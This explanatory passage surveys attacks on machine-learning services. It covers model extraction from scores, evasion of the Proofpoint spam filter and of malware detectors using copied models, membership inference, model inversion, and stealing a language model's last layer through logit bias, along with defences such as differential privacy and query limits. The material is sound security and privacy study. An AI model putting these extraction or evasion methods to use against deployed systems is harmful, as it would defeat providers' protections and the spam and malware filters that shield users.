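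Rounding the confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attacks that copied multiclass logistic models. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because different leaves then returned the same score and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

### Training a copy on the scores

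A neural network's equations are too complex to solve directly, so the attacker submits many inputs and trains their own network to return the same probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 2,225 queries to get a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 to reach 99.96%.

Copying a model took more queries when the attacker saw only labels. For two-class linear models, a label-only attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For neural networks, label-only attacks used about 108,200 queries per model and produced copies that agreed with the originals 99.2% of the time.

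An attacker may not need such an accurate copy. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and others in which a copy that agreed with its target only about 80% of the time was enough to prepare transfer attacks. For common image classes, an attacker can download a similar model instead of copying the target. Scores are more valuable when the target is something like a company's private spam filter, because no similar model is public.

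### The Proofpoint spam filter

The researchers who copied Proofpoint's spam filter used this method. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) contains their code and the scores they collected, published to accompany a conference talk. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the details. The email headers contained several scores, and the researchers picked one that was closely related to the others. It was usually between 1 and 999, and a higher value meant a safer email. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order, and then searched this copy of the filter for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones.

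MITRE ATLAS concludes that malicious emails written with this knowledge bypassed the filter, while NVD describes delivery of malicious emails only as the attacker's goal. The copied score was an interim value, as Proofpoint pointed out, so a better score doesn't prove that an email would have reached the inbox. The company adds that its newer engine scores mail differently for each recipient, which would make scores from one mailbox a poor guide to another.

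The catalogue has two similar cases involving malware detectors. Researchers testing a product from the security company Cylance switched on detailed logging and found reputation scores in the logs. They worked out which attributes made a file look safe and added these to malware. In the other case, researchers scanned a collection of files with a Kaspersky product and trained a copy of its detector on the verdicts. They also reverse-engineered the software that prepared files for the detector. They then used the copy to alter malicious files, most of which escaped detection.

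### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they had cancer.

The attack works because many models are more confident on records they have seen before. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited this with "shadow models", which imitate the target:

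1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it.
2. They query each shadow model with records from its training data and with records it has never seen, and save the probabilities.
3. They train a second kind of model, the attack model, to tell the two groups apart from the probabilities.
4. They query the target with the record in question and give the returned probabilities to the attack model.

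An attacker who has suitable data needs to query the target only once per record. Without such data, the attacker can generate it with a score-guided search, changing a random record until the target assigns it to a class with enough confidence. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 artificial records this way, using an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million in total.

Their main experiment used shopping records from 10,000 customers, sorted into 100 types of shopper. Half of the records they tested were from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the typical type of shopper, 94% of the records that the attack identified as training data really were training data when Google's service had trained the model, and 74% were when Amazon's service had.

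These models had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of the training data that didn't help with new data. In a related test, Google's model was 99.9% accurate on its training data and 66% accurate on new records. The attack failed when this gap was small. On a two-class census task, the model was about 84% accurate on both training and new records, and the attack's precision was 50.3%. Shokri and colleagues also point out that two class probabilities add up to one, so the attacker has only a single number to work with. A two-class spam filter that generalises well should therefore leak little to this attack.

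They tested several defences on their own neural networks, trained on the shopping data and on Texas hospital records. Regularisation reduces overfitting by penalising large parameters during training.

| Defence | Attack accuracy, shopping | Model accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital | Model accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Top three classes only | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
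| Rounding to one decimal | 89% | 66% | 81% | 55% |
| Label only | 66% | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Moderate regularisation | 77% | 72% | 66% | 56% |
| Strong regularisation | 53% | 63% | 52% | 35% |

Rounding the scores barely weakened the attack. Moderate regularisation weakened it more and also made the models more accurate, so an operator has good reason to use it anyway. Strong regularisation stopped the attack almost completely but made the hospital model much less useful.

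Later work found that the attack doesn't need shadow models or a trained attack model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a simple threshold rule came close to the original attack's accuracy.

Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members also makes the attack look more useful than it often would be. On the undefended shopping model, the attack found all the members, but 13% of the records it flagged were not members, so it wrongly flagged about 15% of non-members. At that rate, if an attacker had 10,000 candidate records and only 100 were in the training data, the attack would flag those 100 and about 1,480 others. Only 6% of the flagged records would be members.

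### Membership inference from labels alone

Even a single label gives some information. The attacker can guess that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly, and that it wasn't if the model makes a mistake. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2.

For Google's shopping model, this gives 0.5 + (0.999 − 0.656) / 2, or 67%.

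Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues do better in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) by measuring how far each record lies from the decision boundary. Records far from the boundary are more likely to be training data. In logistic regression, this distance is the absolute value of the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example the length is √5, so the point (1, 0) lies 1/√5, or 0.45, from the boundary, and (0, 1) lies 0.89 from it. The distance therefore contains the same information as the hidden score, and an attacker can estimate the distance with HopSkipJump.

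On image classifiers, this attack did at least as well as one that saw all the probabilities. On other kinds of data, the researchers measured how often random changes to a record altered its label. With 10,000 queries, this method came within four percentage points of the attacks that used scores.

The result undermines defences that hide membership by altering the scores. One such defence, MemGuard, protected against the score-based attack but had almost no effect on the label-only attack, because it leaves the labels unchanged.

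Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested small training sets, on which models overfit heavily, and their attacks became less accurate as the sets grew. *OSLO* (2024) reports that existing label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few members when only a few false positives are acceptable. Labels therefore leak information about membership, but attackers may rarely be able to identify individual members with confidence.

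### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a class, searching for the input that the model gives the highest probability of belonging to it. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart introduced the best-known version in 2015, using a model that recognised 40 people from small photographs. For someone in the training data, the search could produce a recognisable face.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attacker who sees only scores needs about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face. Each photograph had 10,304 pixels, so this is about two queries per pixel, as many as a single two-sided gradient estimate needs. Reconstructing all 40 faces would take more than 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 41,216 by copying the model and inverting the copy on their own computer. The faces looked the same as those from the original model.

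Shokri and colleagues argue that inversion produces an average of the features typical of a class, not actual training data. They say the average looks like a person only because every picture in the class shows that person. When they inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, where a single class contains many different aeroplanes or many different dogs, the results were unrecognisable. Inverting a spam filter would probably reveal typical spam vocabulary and not anyone's email.

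They make a similar point about an earlier inversion attack, which inferred patients' genetic traits from a model that recommends drug doses. The attack was only 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. The model had learned a medical fact that applies to everyone, so leaving a patient's record out of the training data would hardly have protected that patient.

Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, stores selected training examples among its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues solved for these parameters and recovered recognisable copies of individual handwritten digits.

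### What token probabilities reveal about a language model

A large language model has far too many parameters for an attacker to recover them all from scores, but its last layer is vulnerable. The model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension between 4,096 and 8,192.

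Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. For two prompts, it returns the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). For a third, it returns (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every further list will also be a linear combination of the first two. An attacker who collects enough lists can find the hidden dimension by counting how many are linearly independent.

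Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. The service returned log-probabilities only for the top five tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias B, the attacker can push any token i into the top five and compare it with a reference token R:

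z_R − z_i = ln(p_R / p_i) + B.

Each query reveals four logits relative to the reference token. With enough queries, the attacker can also calculate W, up to an unknown h by h transformation.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
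| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct. The attack had little immediate practical use, since the last layer is a small part of the model and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the other layers. But the hidden dimension often indicates a model's overall size, which companies tend to keep secret.

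An attacker can recover logits even when the probabilities are hidden, as long as users can still set a bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then works out its logit from the bias needed. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities were visible.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggest forbidding users to combine a bias with visible probabilities, or replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens. A provider could also disguise the hidden dimension by appending random numbers to the model's internal list. The researchers made GPT-2 Small's dimension appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

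An LLM judge that returns only grades is much less vulnerable to this attack. To find the hidden dimension, the attacker needs logits for a number of tokens larger than that dimension. Even exact probabilities for grades from 1 to 9 would give only nine logits per reply, and the hidden dimension is usually in the thousands.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one training record. A training method has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

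P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the data, access to the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The limit is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5, so a guarantee with a large ε may offer very little protection.

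The limit applies to the finished model, so it holds for any number of queries and any form of output, including labels alone. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that differential privacy and strong regularisation were the only defences that substantially reduced leakage, including for unusual records. However, differential privacy may lower accuracy considerably when ε is small.

Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. This method is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover all the weights with d + 1 queries. Protecting the parameters in the same way would require a different guarantee, and they leave open how it would work.

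### Limits on queries

MITRE ATLAS recommends defending against both extraction and membership inference by limiting queries and returning fewer or less precise results. Query limits work best against attacks on large models. Finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries, which a provider could plausibly notice. Limits are much less useful when an attacker can copy a logistic model with 41 queries or infer membership with one query per record.

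The detectors that look for near-copies of earlier inputs would probably also miss many extraction attacks. Equation solving works with random inputs that need not resemble each other, and the attacker can submit them all in one batch.

For language models, Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries a user could send for each prompt. The limit would have to be the same whatever the model's hidden dimension, or it would reveal that dimension. To stop an attacker from using several accounts, the provider would have to keep a shared record of all users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.
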